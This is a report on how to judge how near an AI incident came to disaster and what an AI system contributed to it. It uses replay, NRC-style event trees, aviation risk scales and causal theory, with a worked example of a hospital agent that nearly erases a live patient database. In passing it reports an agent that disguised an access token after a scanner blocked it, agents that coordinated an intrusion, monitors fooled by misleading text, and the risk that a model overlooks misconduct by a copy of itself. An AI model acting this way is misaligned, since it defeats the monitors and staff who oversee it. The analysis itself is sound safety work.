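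Replay can also test whether a barrier missing from the original run would have helped. Canale and Soulis had AI supervisors follow recorded runs and let each one replace a single irreversible action before it took effect. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol raised the success rate of failing runs by 45 percentage points when it read the whole run afterwards and knew that the run had failed. The gain was only 31 points when it had to follow the run step by step without knowing the outcome. The other three models that did both tasks showed no clear difference. A hospital choosing a monitor should therefore test it on unfinished runs, because a model that explains a near miss well afterwards might not have stopped it.

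### What this very run would have produced

Reruns show how often something happens. A patient's lawyer might ask the narrower question of whether the agent would have left the database alone on that particular night if the page had been correct. A fresh sample cannot settle this, because it replaces that night's random draws with new ones.

In *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) keep the random draws the same by using the Gumbel-max sampling method. For each possible token, the software takes the logarithm of its probability and adds a random number from a fixed distribution, the Gumbel distribution. It picks the token with the highest total. This method gives each token exactly the chance of selection that the model assigned it. Investigators can then change the input, let the model calculate new probabilities and reuse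 the original random numbers.

Suppose the agent can either delete the database or ask a person first. The probabilities of these options are 60% and 40% with the mistaken page, and 30% and 70% with the correct page. The table shows two runs with different random numbers.

| | Delete | Ask first | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run A, mistaken page | −0.51 + 0.30 = −0.21 | −0.92 + 0.20 = −0.72 | Delete |
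| Run A, correct page | −1.20 + 0.30 = −0.90 | −0.36 + 0.20 = −0.16 | Ask first |
| Run B, mistaken page | −0.51 + 1.50 = 0.99 | −0.92 + 0.10 = −0.82 | Delete |
| Run B, correct page | −1.20 + 1.50 = 0.30 | −0.36 + 0.10 = −0.26 | Delete |

The agent chose to delete the database in both runs, but a correct page would have prevented this only in run A. Of all the runs in which the agent originally chose deletion, half would still end in deletion if the page were correct and the random draws stayed the same. In a fresh sample with the correct page, the chance of deletion is 30%. Both figures are right, but they measure different things. Closeness depends on what could have followed from a given point, so measuring it requires fresh samples. Testing whether the page made the difference that night requires reusing the original draws.

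Chatzi and colleagues' method requires the software to store the state of its random-number generator at every token, which takes little memory. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that works from the generated text alone, inferring which random numbers could have produced it and sampling from those. This suits an investigation better, since hardly anyone stores the random numbers, but it gives a range of possible answers instead of one.

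In one demonstration, a model wrote a story about a Captain Lyra, who finds a treasure island and loses everything. Chatzi and colleagues changed the name to Maeve and had the model continue. When the model used new random draws to choose its words, the story diverged after a few words. When it reused the original draws, the next sentences stayed nearly the same. The ending still changed, although the name seems irrelevant to the plot, and the captain wished for a lost love and got him back.

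A serious difficulty with using this as evidence is that different sampling methods can produce the same probabilities but different answers about what would have happened in a particular run. Suppose the software instead lists the options from most to least likely and draws a number from 0 to 100. With the mistaken page, deletion comes first and covers 0 to 60. With the correct page, asking comes first and covers 0 to 70. Any draw that led to deletion before now leads to asking, so the correct page would have prevented every deletion. Under the Gumbel-max method, it would have prevented half of them. No number of reruns can show which answer is right, so investigators would have to know how the supplier's software made its draws.

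The method also always raises the probability of the token the model originally wrote, as *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) points out. Here it raised deletion from 30% to 50%. This can mislead when the change gives that token a different meaning. If the agent picked option "1" from a menu and the change reorders the menu, the method still favours "1", whatever "1" now does. Long runs are also a problem, because a sentence that becomes one token longer shifts every later draw by one place.

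### Asking AI to find the decisive step

An agent's run may have hundreds of steps, and testing each by replay is expensive. Researchers have therefore tried having AI models read the transcript and identify the step that went wrong. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failures by teams of AI agents. For each failure, a model has to identify the agent responsible and the decisive error, which is the earliest mistake that, if corrected, would have made the run succeed.

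Three experts found these errors by reading the logs, without replaying the runs. They spent a total of 84 hours and were unsure of between 15% and 30% of their own answers before they discussed them. The best scores in 2025 were 53.5% for naming the right agent and 14.2% for naming the right step.

Newer models have not solved the problem on their own. In *DeFA*, Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave three recent models the whole log at once, and the models found the right step only 15% to 18% of the time. Having the models first map how each step used the results of earlier ones raised the best scores to 72.3% for identifying the right agent and 52.7% for the right step.

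Some 2026 results look far better still, but they come from a later benchmark, Who&When Pro, in which the failures were caused deliberately by adding an instruction to an agent's prompt at one step so that it would make a mistake there. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) and *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) both found the right step more than 90% of the time on these failures. The same methods did much worse on failures that agents had produced by themselves.

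| Method | Right step, inserted errors | Right step, natural failures |
|---|---|---|
| Duan and colleagues | 91% | 27% |
| Jin and colleagues | 91% | 27% to 45%, depending on the benchmark |
| Deng and colleagues | 80% | 53% |

Inserted errors can leave traces that reveal their location. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, found that in one of the systems in Who&When Pro, the agent's written reasoning stops after the inserted error. Choosing the last step that contains any reasoning therefore identifies the inserted error 99.7% of the time, regardless of what the reasoning says. Models trained on this system's labels scored almost 100%, but their scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points when Xu and Gao filled in reasoning for the later steps.

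On another benchmark, a simple program that looked at the words of each step separately beat GPT-4.1 on inserted errors, 66% to 48%, but lost on natural failures, 20% to 55%. Such traces may not explain the whole gap in the table. Duan and colleagues, for example, had 6,257 inserted failures and only 218 natural ones in their main comparison, so their method also had far fewer natural failures to learn from.

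Near misses are natural failures, so the right-hand column applies to them. A tool that finds the right step between a quarter and half of the time can suggest where to begin a replay, but its output shouldn't go into a report as a finding.

The correct answers are also less certain in long runs. For *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three people marked the critical error in each of 486 failed runs. Their agreement was 0.91 for runs averaging 29 steps and 0.67 for coding runs averaging 120 steps, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

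Investigators can use replay to get around such disagreements by scoring a diagnosis on whether the proposed correction works. Canale and Soulis tested 13 models this way. The best raised the agent's success rate by 51 percentage points over the placebo, though the differences between the models were too small to rank them reliably. For 5 of the 62 failures, no model proposed a correction that worked. The models that agreed most with the others about where a run had gone wrong were not always the best at repairing it.

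A correction that prevents a failure in a replay may not identify the original mistake. If an agent deletes the wrong file, it might recover by restoring a copy ten steps later, but failing to restore the copy did not cause the deletion.

As Canale and Soulis recount, *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) showed that models attribute failures more accurately when they have the full record of a run and an environment for reproducing it.

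### What nobody can rerun

Investigators can replay an event only if they still have the model. OpenAI, for instance, deactivated the main model behind the Hugging Face attack. Dehghantanha and Homayoun warn that even when a model is still available, a service may route requests to different models without notice, so a set of 300 reruns could mix outputs from several. Investigators outside the supplier can replay only the components they control.

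Tools and websites change too. Saved copies of the pages the agent read solve part of the problem, but in a rerun the agent may request a page it didn't open the first time. The simulation then has to supply today's version, an invented one or an error message. The further a rerun departs from the original, the more it depends on the investigators' guesses. Reruns are therefore more reliable for predicting the agent's next few actions than for the long sequences of actions that end in catastrophe.

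A model may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. When the rerun starts, the model has no new clues, because it receives exactly the input it received in the real event. Clues appear later, when a simulated email system answers too quickly or every patient has an invented name. A model that notices them might become more careful, or more reckless because it thinks its actions have no real consequences. Investigators can compare the reruns in which the model states that the environment is a simulation, as happened in Anthropic's PyPI case, with those in which it doesn't. However, a model could notice without writing it down.

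Events involving groups of agents are even harder to replay. In the Hugging Face attack, investigators could rerun one agent with the others' messages held fixed, but then the others could not react to anything it did differently. Letting all 700 or so agents respond would make each rerun as large as the original attack.

People's reactions can't be rerun at all. The hospital could stage a drill at two in the morning to see how many of its administrators notice a countdown. That would be useful evidence about administrators in general, although staff who suspect a drill may watch their screens more closely. It would not show what the administrator on duty that night would have done if the phone had rung at 02:23. For the Chinese ship, investigators could give the chatbot the same intelligence a thousand times and count how often it invents a nuclear cargo, but that would not show how China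 would have responded to a boarding.

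## Estimating how close an event came to catastrophe

The path from a near miss to a catastrophe is usually too long to rerun in full. Investigators can instead divide it into steps, estimate the probability of each and multiply the results. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has done this for decades in its accident sequence precursor programme. A precursor is an event at a nuclear plant that could have led to reactor core damage.

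### How the NRC calculates closeness

In 1978 a review group urged the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to analyse real events with the methods it already used for hypothetical accidents. The next year, a reactor core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted, and the NRC set up the Accident Sequence Precursor programme in response. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) explains how the programme works.

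Nuclear plants must report certain events to the NRC, and an initial screening discards about 85% of the reports. Analysts examine the rest with a computer model of the plant involved. The model consists largely of event trees. Each tree starts with something going wrong, such as a loss of outside power, and branches at every safety system according to whether that system works. The branches have probabilities based on operating experience. For example, the model uses a probability of about 1.5% that an emergency diesel generator is out of service for maintenance or testing at any given moment.

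The analyst then changes the model to match the event. Suppose a storm cuts off a plant's outside power and one of its two emergency generators fails to start. The analyst treats both failures as certain but keeps the usual probability of failure for the other generator, which started but might not have. The model then adds up the probabilities of all the paths that lead to core damage. If the analyst treated every success as certain too, the result would be zero for every event that ended without core damage.

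The analyst also considers whether the operators could have repaired or bypassed the failed equipment and tests how much the result depends on uncertain assumptions. A second analyst checks the work, and the plant's owner has 30 days to comment on any precursor.

Some precursors are hidden faults, such as a pump that was broken for a month when nobody needed it. The NRC calculates how much such a fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted, and uses the same thresholds as for sudden events.

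| Probability of core damage, or increase in it | NRC's term |
|---|---|
| At least 1 in 1,000,000 | Precursor |
| At least 1 in 10,000 | Important precursor |
| At least 1 in 1,000 | Significant precursor |

For sudden events, the lowest threshold for a precursor is higher at some plants. In March 2024, a transformer at the Waterford plant in Louisiana failed and caught fire, and the reactor shut down automatically. *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) gives a core damage probability of 6 in a million. This was below Waterford's threshold of 18 in a million, so the event did not count as a precursor.

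The NRC received 165 event reports in 2024 and analysed 24 of them. Nine were precursors, and an inspection finding added a tenth. There were 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, the fewest in any ten-year period since the programme began. Two of the 74, both losses of outside power, account for about 65% of the total risk, which would not be visible in a simple count of near misses.

The NRC has identified 57 significant precursors since 1969. The highest probability on the list is 40%, for a 1975 fire at Browns Ferry in Alabama. An engineer checking for air leaks with a candle set fire to cables that controlled the safety systems.

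On March 5, 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered a football-sized hole in the lid of the reactor vessel, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Improvements Resulting From Davis-Besse Incident*. Acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel, leaving only a stainless steel lining about three-eighths of an inch thick, which the NRC says was not meant to provide structural strength. If the lining had burst, the reactor would have lost cooling water.

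The plant's emergency cooling for such an accident also had faults. Debris might have clogged the sump that recirculates the water, and the high-pressure pumps might have failed. The NRC estimated that all these faults together had raised the probability of core damage by 0.006, or about 1 in 170. Even with a hole in the reactor's lid, the core would have been damaged only if the lining had burst and the emergency cooling had failed.

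An event with a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to catastrophe can still be an important warning. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant. The NRC later estimated that the event had about a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to core damage. Eighteen months after the Davis-Besse event, the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, and part of the core melted.

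### An event tree for the hospital

This example applies the same method to the hospital's agent, using invented probabilities. The harm is the permanent loss of patient records. By 02:14 one barrier, the permissions that should have kept the agent away from the live database, has already failed. Two barriers remain. An AI monitor checks scheduled erasures and alerts an administrator, who can cancel them. If the erasure goes ahead, the hospital can restore the records from backups.

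Suppose cancellation fails 20% of the time and the backups fail 5% of the time. Closeness at 02:14 is then

0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01, or 1%.

The administrator did cancel the erasure, but as in the NRC's method, that success does not count as certain.

Multiplying these figures assumes that the backups are just as reliable when cancellation fails as at other times. They may not be. If the monitor consults the internal guide that wrongly labels the live database as a test copy, it may dismiss the erasure as routine. Another agent, which manages the backups, may have stopped copying the database because nobody needs backups of a test copy. Suppose that, with the mistake in the guide, cancellation fails 60% of the time, and the backups fail in 30% of the cases in which cancellation has failed. Closeness is now

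0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, or 18%.

| What happens after 02:14 | Barriers independent | Barriers share a weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Administrator cancels the erasure | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Erasure goes ahead, backups work | 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.19 | 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 |
| Erasure goes ahead, backups fail | 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01 | 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 |

The shared weakness makes the worst outcome 18 times as likely. The hospital could easily miss this if it tested the monitor and the backups separately, using databases that the guide labels correctly.

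The figures also depend on when closeness is estimated. With 39 seconds left and no cancellation yet, the chance that nobody would act was much higher than at 02:14. If that chance had risen from 20% to 90%, closeness would have been 4.5% even if the barriers were independent.

### Why related models may fail together

When several backups fail for the same reason, nuclear engineers call it a common-cause failure. In 1975, resin beads leaked into the water supply of the Kewaunee plant in Wisconsin and clogged the strainers of all its emergency feedwater pumps. If three pumps each fail 1% of the time, all three should fail together only once in a million times, but only if their failures are independent, and these pumps all drew the same dirty water. The NRC put the probability of core damage at 3%.

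AI companies often monitor a model with another of their own models, or even with a second copy of the same one. These models learned from much the same text by similar methods, so they are likely to share some blind spots. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company had more similar errors, but the most accurate models tended to make the same mistakes even when they came from different companies.

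Misleading statements in the text they read fooled Anthropic's monitors in the PyPI case, and such statements could also fool a monitor from another company. A model might also deliberately overlook misconduct by a copy of itself, a risk that doesn't arise with mechanical equipment such as a pump.

Barriers that work in different ways are less likely to fail together. The hospital could set its database to block any deletion unless two people have approved it, regardless of the guide. To find out how often two barriers fail on the same cases, testers should try the second on the cases that got past the first. A monitor that catches 95% of all errors may catch a much smaller share of those that a related model missed.

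### Simpler scales from aviation

Airlines have too many near misses to build an event tree for each. Many use the event risk classification, a scale that an industry working group called ARMS (Aviation Risk Management Solutions) developed. ICAO's *Aviation Risk Management Solutions (ARMS) and Event Risk Classification (ERC)* (2024), guidance from the UN's aviation agency, describes its two questions:

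- If the event had escalated into an accident, what would have been the most credible outcome?
- How effective were the barriers that remained between the event and that accident?

Each question has four possible answers. The combined answers give a score from 1, for a harmless event, to 2,500, for one in which almost nothing remained to prevent an aircraft catastrophe. The score does not account for how likely the event is to happen again. An airline can add up its scores to get what the ICAO calls the "historic" amount of risk it took.

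*The common European risk classification scheme*, published by the EU's aviation safety agency (EASA), sets out a more detailed version. A letter stands for the severity of the possible accident, and a number stands for the barriers that were left. Assessors identify the barrier that stopped the event, then add its weight to the weights of any later barriers that remained. A warning system has a weight of 3, and a late recovery by the crew has a weight of 1. Luck, which the scheme calls "providence", is in a category of final protections that also has a weight of 1.

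Suppose a warning system prevents a collision that could have killed more than 100 people, with late recovery and final protections still available. The weights add up to 5, which the scheme's tables convert into a risk value of 1,000. If only luck prevented the same collision, the weight is 1 and the risk value is 100,000, a hundred times as high, although the outcome was the same.

The UK Airprox Board, a panel that reviews encounters in which aircraft may have come too close, sorts these encounters into five non-numerical categories. Category A means a serious risk of collision, B that safety was not assured, C no risk of collision, D too little information to decide, and E that normal safety standards applied. In one case, a military pilot reported passing within about five feet vertically and five metres horizontally of an unknown object. The board could not identify the object but still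 put the event in category B.

### Whether these scales work for AI

The two ARMS questions apply to almost any AI event, but the numbers do not transfer as well. Under the EU scheme, the monitor's alert at the hospital would count as a warning system, with a weight of 3, and the backups as a final protection, with a weight of 1. The total is 4 in both versions of the event tree, although closeness is 1% in one and 18% in the other, because the fixed weights don't account for a weakness that two barriers share.

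They also reflect aviation accidents, in which little can save an aircraft after the crew's last attempt to recover. In computing, the last barrier may be the strongest, since a good backup can reverse a deletion completely. The ICAO notes that the ARMS scale was not designed for other industries, requires a model of the barriers in the field concerned, and assumes that accidents develop as a linear sequence of events. That assumption does not hold for an attack by hundreds of agents that exchange messages.

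The Airprox categories transfer more easily because they need no weights. Category D is particularly useful because it lets a panel record that the evidence is insufficient. The UK Airprox Board rarely uses it. Its *Assessment Summary Sheet for UKAB Meeting on Wednesday 10th September 2025* (2025) lists one of 20 cases in category D, one in A and eight in B. D would probably be much more common for AI events. For example, the claim that a false intelligence report nearly started a war with China belongs in D on the public evidence.

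*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) sets out eight criteria for deciding which incidents need an international response and applies them to ten real AI incidents. In one, a platform for AI agents had exposed its database. The actual harm scored 2 to 3 out of 5, but it could have reached 4 to 5 if someone had exploited the weakness. A criterion for near misses triggered an alert that the actual harm alone would not have.

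This criterion is met if a narrowly averted incident revealed a weakness that affects other systems or countries. It is a sensible way to decide whom to warn, but it does not measure how narrowly the harm was averted. The criteria also excluded an alleged ricin poisoning plot that Gomez and colleagues list as a near miss.

### How knowing the outcome distorts judgement

All these scales rely on people to judge what might have happened. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students, NASA employees and contractors to assess a fictional manager of a spacecraft project. Under time pressure, the manager had skipped a peer review and an investigation of a possible design flaw. In one version of the story, the mission succeeded. In another, the flaw caused a problem, but the spacecraft survived because the sun happened to be in the right position.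 In a third, the sun was in the wrong position and the spacecraft was lost.

The manager's decisions were the same in every version, but people rated the manager about as highly after the near miss as after the trouble-free mission, and lower after the loss.

In another experiment, participants had to decide whether to drive a rover on Mars through a likely sandstorm, which had a 40% chance of wrecking its wheels. Some of them learned that the rover had come through earlier storms undamaged. About 75% of this group chose to drive, compared with 13% of the others. Both groups estimated the risk of failure at 40%, so the earlier escapes had made people more comfortable with the danger without changing their estimate of it.

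In a later study, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin reversed this effect by adding a sign of how badly things could have gone. Their story about a home that earlier hurricanes had left undamaged also mentioned that a tree had crushed a neighbour's empty car. A report on an AI near miss should therefore describe the harm that nearly occurred as well as state that none did. But a vivid description can make people more cautious without being evidence that the harm was likely.

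Hindsight distorts estimates of probability. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight*, Fischhoff (1975) had people read about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, then estimate the probability of four possible outcomes. Those who did not know the result gave a British victory a probability of 34% on average. Those who had read that the British won gave it 57%, although they were supposed to judge from the same description of events. The average estimate for a Gurkha victory was 21% among people who did not know the result and 38% among those who had read that the Gurkhas won.

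In another experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, and most of the bias remained. Reviewers of a near miss know that the catastrophe did not happen, so they will probably underestimate how likely it was. Telling them to ignore the outcome is unlikely to be enough. The hospital could instead give outside reviewers the records up to 02:14 and ask what they expect to happen next. This would be much harder for a famous event such as the Hugging Face intrusion.

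The word "almost" also complicates these estimates. Kahneman and Varey (1990), in *Propensities and Counterfactuals*, distinguish what people could expect beforehand (a disposition) from signs during the event that an outcome was approaching (a propensity). People say that something almost happened only when they see a strong propensity. They would say that an outsider almost won a horse race if it led until the last few metres, but not that a favourite almost won if it trailed throughout, even though the favourite had the best chance at the start.

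By this account, an agent with access to every database in a hospital has a dangerous disposition, but nothing has almost happened yet. Once the countdown to the erasure is running, there is also a propensity. This roughly matches the difference between a hazard and a near miss. However, people judge that something almost happened by visible progress towards it, which can be misleading. A countdown that stops with 39 seconds left feels very close to catastrophe even if the backups were certain to work. Cotra's estimate for the July attack also measures progress along a path.

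### Missing data

The NRC can estimate how often a generator fails because many similar generators have run for decades. Nobody has comparable data for AI monitors. Companies also replace their models every few months, so a measured failure rate may soon be out of date.

Rerunning an event can supply some of the missing figures. For the others, investigators can use ranges. Suppose the hospital knows only that cancellation fails between 10% and 60% of the time, and that the backups then fail between 2% and 30% of the time. Closeness is between

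0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002 and 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18.

The upper figure is 90 times the lower one, but even the lower one, a 1 in 500 chance of losing every patient record, is far too high for a routine clean-up task, so the hospital knows enough to act. The NRC also uses ranges when it has no exact figure. Hunter lists seven of the ten precursors from 2024 only as "White", which means a probability between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000.

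Experts can narrow the range of estimates, but confident experts are not always accurate. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method that first tests experts on quantities the organisers already know. Each expert gives a range for each quantity, and those whose ranges are narrow and usually contain the right answer get more weight on the real question. For AI, experts could be asked how often particular monitors had caught planted attacks. This would show who understands monitors, but not necessarily who can predict how a government would respond to a crisis.

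AI agents raise a further problem, because they can try again. A pump does not look for a way round a closed valve, but OpenAI's long-running model disguised an access token after a scanner had blocked it. If a barrier fails 5% of the time and an agent makes 20 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64, or 64%.

An agent's attempts to get past a barrier are not independent, because the agent may learn from each failure or keep repeating an approach that won't work. An event tree for an agent therefore has to use the probability that the barrier holds for the whole run, not for a single attempt.

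### Unknown paths

An event tree includes only the paths that somebody thought of. The NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About Reactor Vessel Head Degradation* records that the agency had called the type of damage at Davis-Besse unforeseen. The NRC's models of most plants still leave out fires or floods that start inside the plant, and some models left out earthquakes until 2017. Analysts have to judge separately whether the missing hazards could change a result.

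The gaps are likely to be larger for AI. Before May 2026, few people drawing an event tree for OpenAI's tests would have included a branch in which agents turn a software store into a message board. Leaving out paths to catastrophe makes an event look further from it than it was. Analysts can allow for this by adding a branch for "some other route", but its probability is a guess. They can state how large that probability would have to be to change their conclusion. If the known paths add up to 1%, an unknown route with a probability of 5% would matter more than all of them combined.

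### The choice of outcome

The estimate also depends on which accident the analyst considers. In an invented example from ARMS (2008), an airliner with 110 passengers almost runs off the end of a runway, and the only damage is a few burst tyres. The most likely accident would have been an overrun with some injuries and perhaps a few deaths, but in the worst case everyone on board would have died. In the EU scheme, raising the possible harm from one death to more than 100 generally multiplies the risk value by 100, even if the barriers are the same.

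The range of possible outcomes is much wider for AI events. The July attack was very close to the theft of more private code, since agents had already taken some, but much further from a takeover. A single score for closeness to "the worst outcome" would depend mostly on which outcome the assessor had in mind.

The NRC avoids this by always calculating the probability of the same outcome, core damage. It does not estimate how many people might die as a result, which would depend on the weather and the evacuation. An AI regulator could choose similar intermediate outcomes, such as a model's weights leaving the company or staff losing the ability to shut an agent down. Investigators could then estimate how close an event came to each outcome without predicting how governments or armies would respond. But people may disagree about how often such an outcome would lead to catastrophe, whereas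 everyone agrees that core damage is itself a disaster.

### Ranking events instead of scoring them

Sometimes investigators can tell which of two events was closer to disaster without estimating the probability of disaster in either. Suppose an AI agent at each of two hospitals schedules the erasure of a patient database. The backups are working at the first hospital but failed a week earlier at the second. If everything else is the same, the event at the second hospital was closer to a permanent loss of records, whatever the chance that somebody would have cancelled the erasure.

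Comparing which barriers failed in two events shows which came closer to catastrophe only when one event had all the failures of the other and at least one more. If one hospital had no backups and another had no monitor, investigators have to judge which barrier mattered more. They could ask several experts to compare many pairs of events and combine the answers into a ranking. The ranking would help a regulator decide which events to investigate first, but even the top-ranked event might have been very unlikely to end in disaster.

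## What it means for an AI system to have been the cause

How close an event came to disaster is a separate question from what the AI system contributed to it. The usual starting point for judging contribution is the but-for test, under which X caused Y if Y would not have happened without X. The editors of the AI Incident Database also use this test. It works well when there is one threat and one barrier, but it can give absurd answers when there are several of either.

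### Where the but-for test fails

The but-for test can fail when something else would have produced the same result. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, uses the example of two children, Suzy and Billy, who throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would have done so a moment later. The bottle would have broken without Suzy's throw, so by the but-for test her throw was not a cause, even though her rock broke the bottle.

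Halpern's other standard case is a forest that burns down after lightning strikes it and an arsonist drops a match. If either alone would have burned it down, neither passes the but-for test. Schaffer argues in *Overdetermining Causes* that when two rocks hit a window at once, each throw is individually a cause. Two software agents could likewise send the same deletion command in the same second, and the supplier of each could then truthfully say that the database would have been lost even without its agent.

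Prevention raises the same difficulty. Suppose the hospital now has two checks on deletions. An AI monitor examines each request and either blocks it or passes it to a human reviewer, who can also refuse it. The agent asks to delete the live patient database, and the monitor blocks the request. If the monitor had passed it on, the reviewer would have refused it. Did the monitor prevent the loss of the database?

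Under the but-for test, the monitor did not prevent the loss of the records, because the reviewer would have stopped the request. The reviewer did not prevent it either, because the monitor had already blocked the request. Yet the records would be gone if neither had been there. A hospital that relied on this test could remove either the monitor or the reviewer as redundant because the other was in place.

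### The Halpern–Pearl definition

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a definition of an "actual cause", meaning a cause of one particular event. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) calls it the most influential definition of its kind, judging by citations. It exists in three versions, and Halpern's from 2015 is the simplest to state. X is an actual cause of Y if:

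1. X and Y both happened.
2. Y would not have happened if X had been different and some chosen set of other facts had stayed as they actually were.
3. X contains nothing superfluous. Without this condition, dropping a lit cigarette and sneezing would together count as a cause of a forest fire.

If the chosen set of facts is empty, the second condition is simply the but-for test.

To apply the definition, investigators write down how each event depends on the others. The hospital case needs only six variables, each representing a statement and equal to 1 if that statement is true and 0 if it is false.

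| Variable | Statement | Equation |
|---|---|---|
| A | The agent requests the deletion | Fixed by outside circumstances |
| M | The monitor is running | Fixed by outside circumstances |
| R | The reviewer is on duty and alert | Fixed by outside circumstances |
| MB | The monitor blocks the request | MB = A × M |
| RB | The reviewer refuses the request | RB = A × R × (1 − MB) |
| D | The hospital loses the database | D = A × (1 − MB) × (1 − RB) |

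The equation for RB contains (1 − MB) because the reviewer sees only the requests that the monitor passes. In the next table, one thing changes at a time and A is always 1.

| Case | M | R | MB | RB | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Monitor off | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Monitor off, RB held at 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Reviewer absent | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The reviewer did not refuse anything that night. With that fact held fixed, the hospital would have lost the database if the monitor had been off, so the monitor was an actual cause of the database's survival. The reviewer's presence was not an actual cause, because the database would have survived without the reviewer whichever facts from that night are held fixed.

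Imagining an alert reviewer who receives the request and somehow does not refuse it is strange. In *Counterfactuals, Causation, and Preemption*, Collins calls a similar supposition about Billy's rock "a little weird" and counts this as a difficulty for theories that hold facts fixed. Still, the supposition matches how people explain such events. They credit the monitor because it stopped the request.

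The result also depends on including RB in the model. Without it, the equation would be D = A × (1 − M) × (1 − R), in which the monitor and the reviewer play identical roles, so only the two together would count as a cause. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) argues that a model must represent the mechanism that blocked the other candidate cause. In the hospital, the evidence for that mechanism is a log showing that the request never reached the reviewer's queue. If the log showed that both had refused the request independently, each would be only part of a cause.

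### The ball, the wall and the window

Philosophers call this problem preemptive prevention. In an example from Michael McDermott (1995), a fielder catches a ball that was flying towards a solid wall with a window behind it. Did the catch keep the window from breaking? *Causes and Explanations*, Halpern and Pearl's main paper on their definition, quotes the philosopher David Lewis, who could see a case for both answers. The ball never reached the wall, so the fielder seems to deserve the credit. But the wall would have protected the window whatever the fielder did.

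In a 2000 paper, Collins compared the wall with a second fielder standing ready behind the first. It is much more natural to say that the first fielder saved the window when the backup is a person, who might drop the ball, than when it is a solid wall, which the ball can't pass through.

Halpern and Pearl reach a similar view. They count the catch as a cause of the window's survival if it is reasonable to consider a scenario in which the catch is missed and there is no wall behind it, but not if the modeller takes the wall for granted.

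The hospital's reviewer is more like the second fielder than the wall, because people who read many false alerts sometimes dismiss a real one. It is therefore reasonable to consider a case in which both checks fail. A setting that makes the database refuse every deletion would be more like the wall.

Whether a blocked request was a near miss depends on what could have happened without the block. Suppose a monitor blocks an AI agent's command to delete records from a database. If the database would have refused the command under any circumstances, the command could not have destroyed the records, and the event was a fault in the agent but not a near miss for the loss of records. If the only other safeguard was a fallible reviewer, the command could have destroyed them, so the event was a near miss and the monitor prevented the harm. The agent's transcript might be identical in both cases.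 A company therefore cannot claim that its monitor prevented a disaster by blocking a request and also claim that the request could never have done any damage.

Most real barriers fall between the wall and the fielder. If the reviewer misses 10% of such requests, the monitor removed a 10% chance of losing the records. Closeness at the moment of the request is below 10%, because the monitor would also have had to fail for the records to be lost.

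A barrier that never acted should not be credited with preventing harm. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) gives the example of a night-shift worker who puts out a small fire before the smoke reaches the sprinkler's sensor. The sprinkler did not prevent the damage. Whether it would have done so without the worker is a separate question, which depends on whether it would have activated in time.

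It can be hard to work out what a backup would have done, because people adjust to one another. In an example from Collins, Billy could push a heavy box alone, but he pushes less because he sees Suzy pushing it with all her strength. In the same way, the reviewer may check requests less carefully because the monitor has already passed them. If the hospital measures the reviewer's accuracy on days when everyone knows the monitor is off, it will overestimate how often the reviewer would catch a request that the monitor had wrongly passed.

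### Barriers that prevent nothing

Halpern discusses an assassin who decides not to poison a victim's coffee and a bodyguard who adds an antidote anyway. Most people would deny that the antidote saved the victim, and under Halpern's 2015 definition it was not by itself a cause of the survival. Similarly, if an AI agent never requests a dangerous deletion, its monitor has not prevented one, however good the monitor is. A year without losses therefore counts as a year of successful prevention only if the records contain dangerous requests that the monitor blocked.

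In a harder case, the assassin adds the poison only because the bodyguard has added the antidote. Under all three versions of the definition, the antidote is a cause of the victim's survival, since the poison was in the coffee. But the assassin would not have added the poison if the bodyguard had done nothing.

A hospital could easily let an agent delete live databases only because it had bought a monitor. If the monitor then blocked a dangerous request, it would count under the definition as having saved the records. But without the monitor, the agent would have had no permission to delete anything, so buying it would not have made the hospital any safer from this danger. Halpern's remedy is to add a judgement about which scenarios are normal, since the equations alone do not provide one.

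### The probability that the harm needed the AI

The hospital example assumes that investigators know the equations. Often they have only statistics on how frequently harm occurs with and without an AI system. From these they can estimate the probability of necessity, a measure that Pearl defined. It is the probability that Y would not have happened without X, given that X and Y both did:

PN = P(Y would be false if X were false | X and Y are both true).

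Suppose that data is lost in 4% of database clean-ups when an agent does the work and in 1% when staff do it. In 1,000 clean-ups by the agent there are 40 losses. Staff would have caused about 10, so at most 10 of the 40 would have happened anyway. At least 30 needed the agent:

PN ≥ (0.04 − 0.01) / 0.04 = 0.75.

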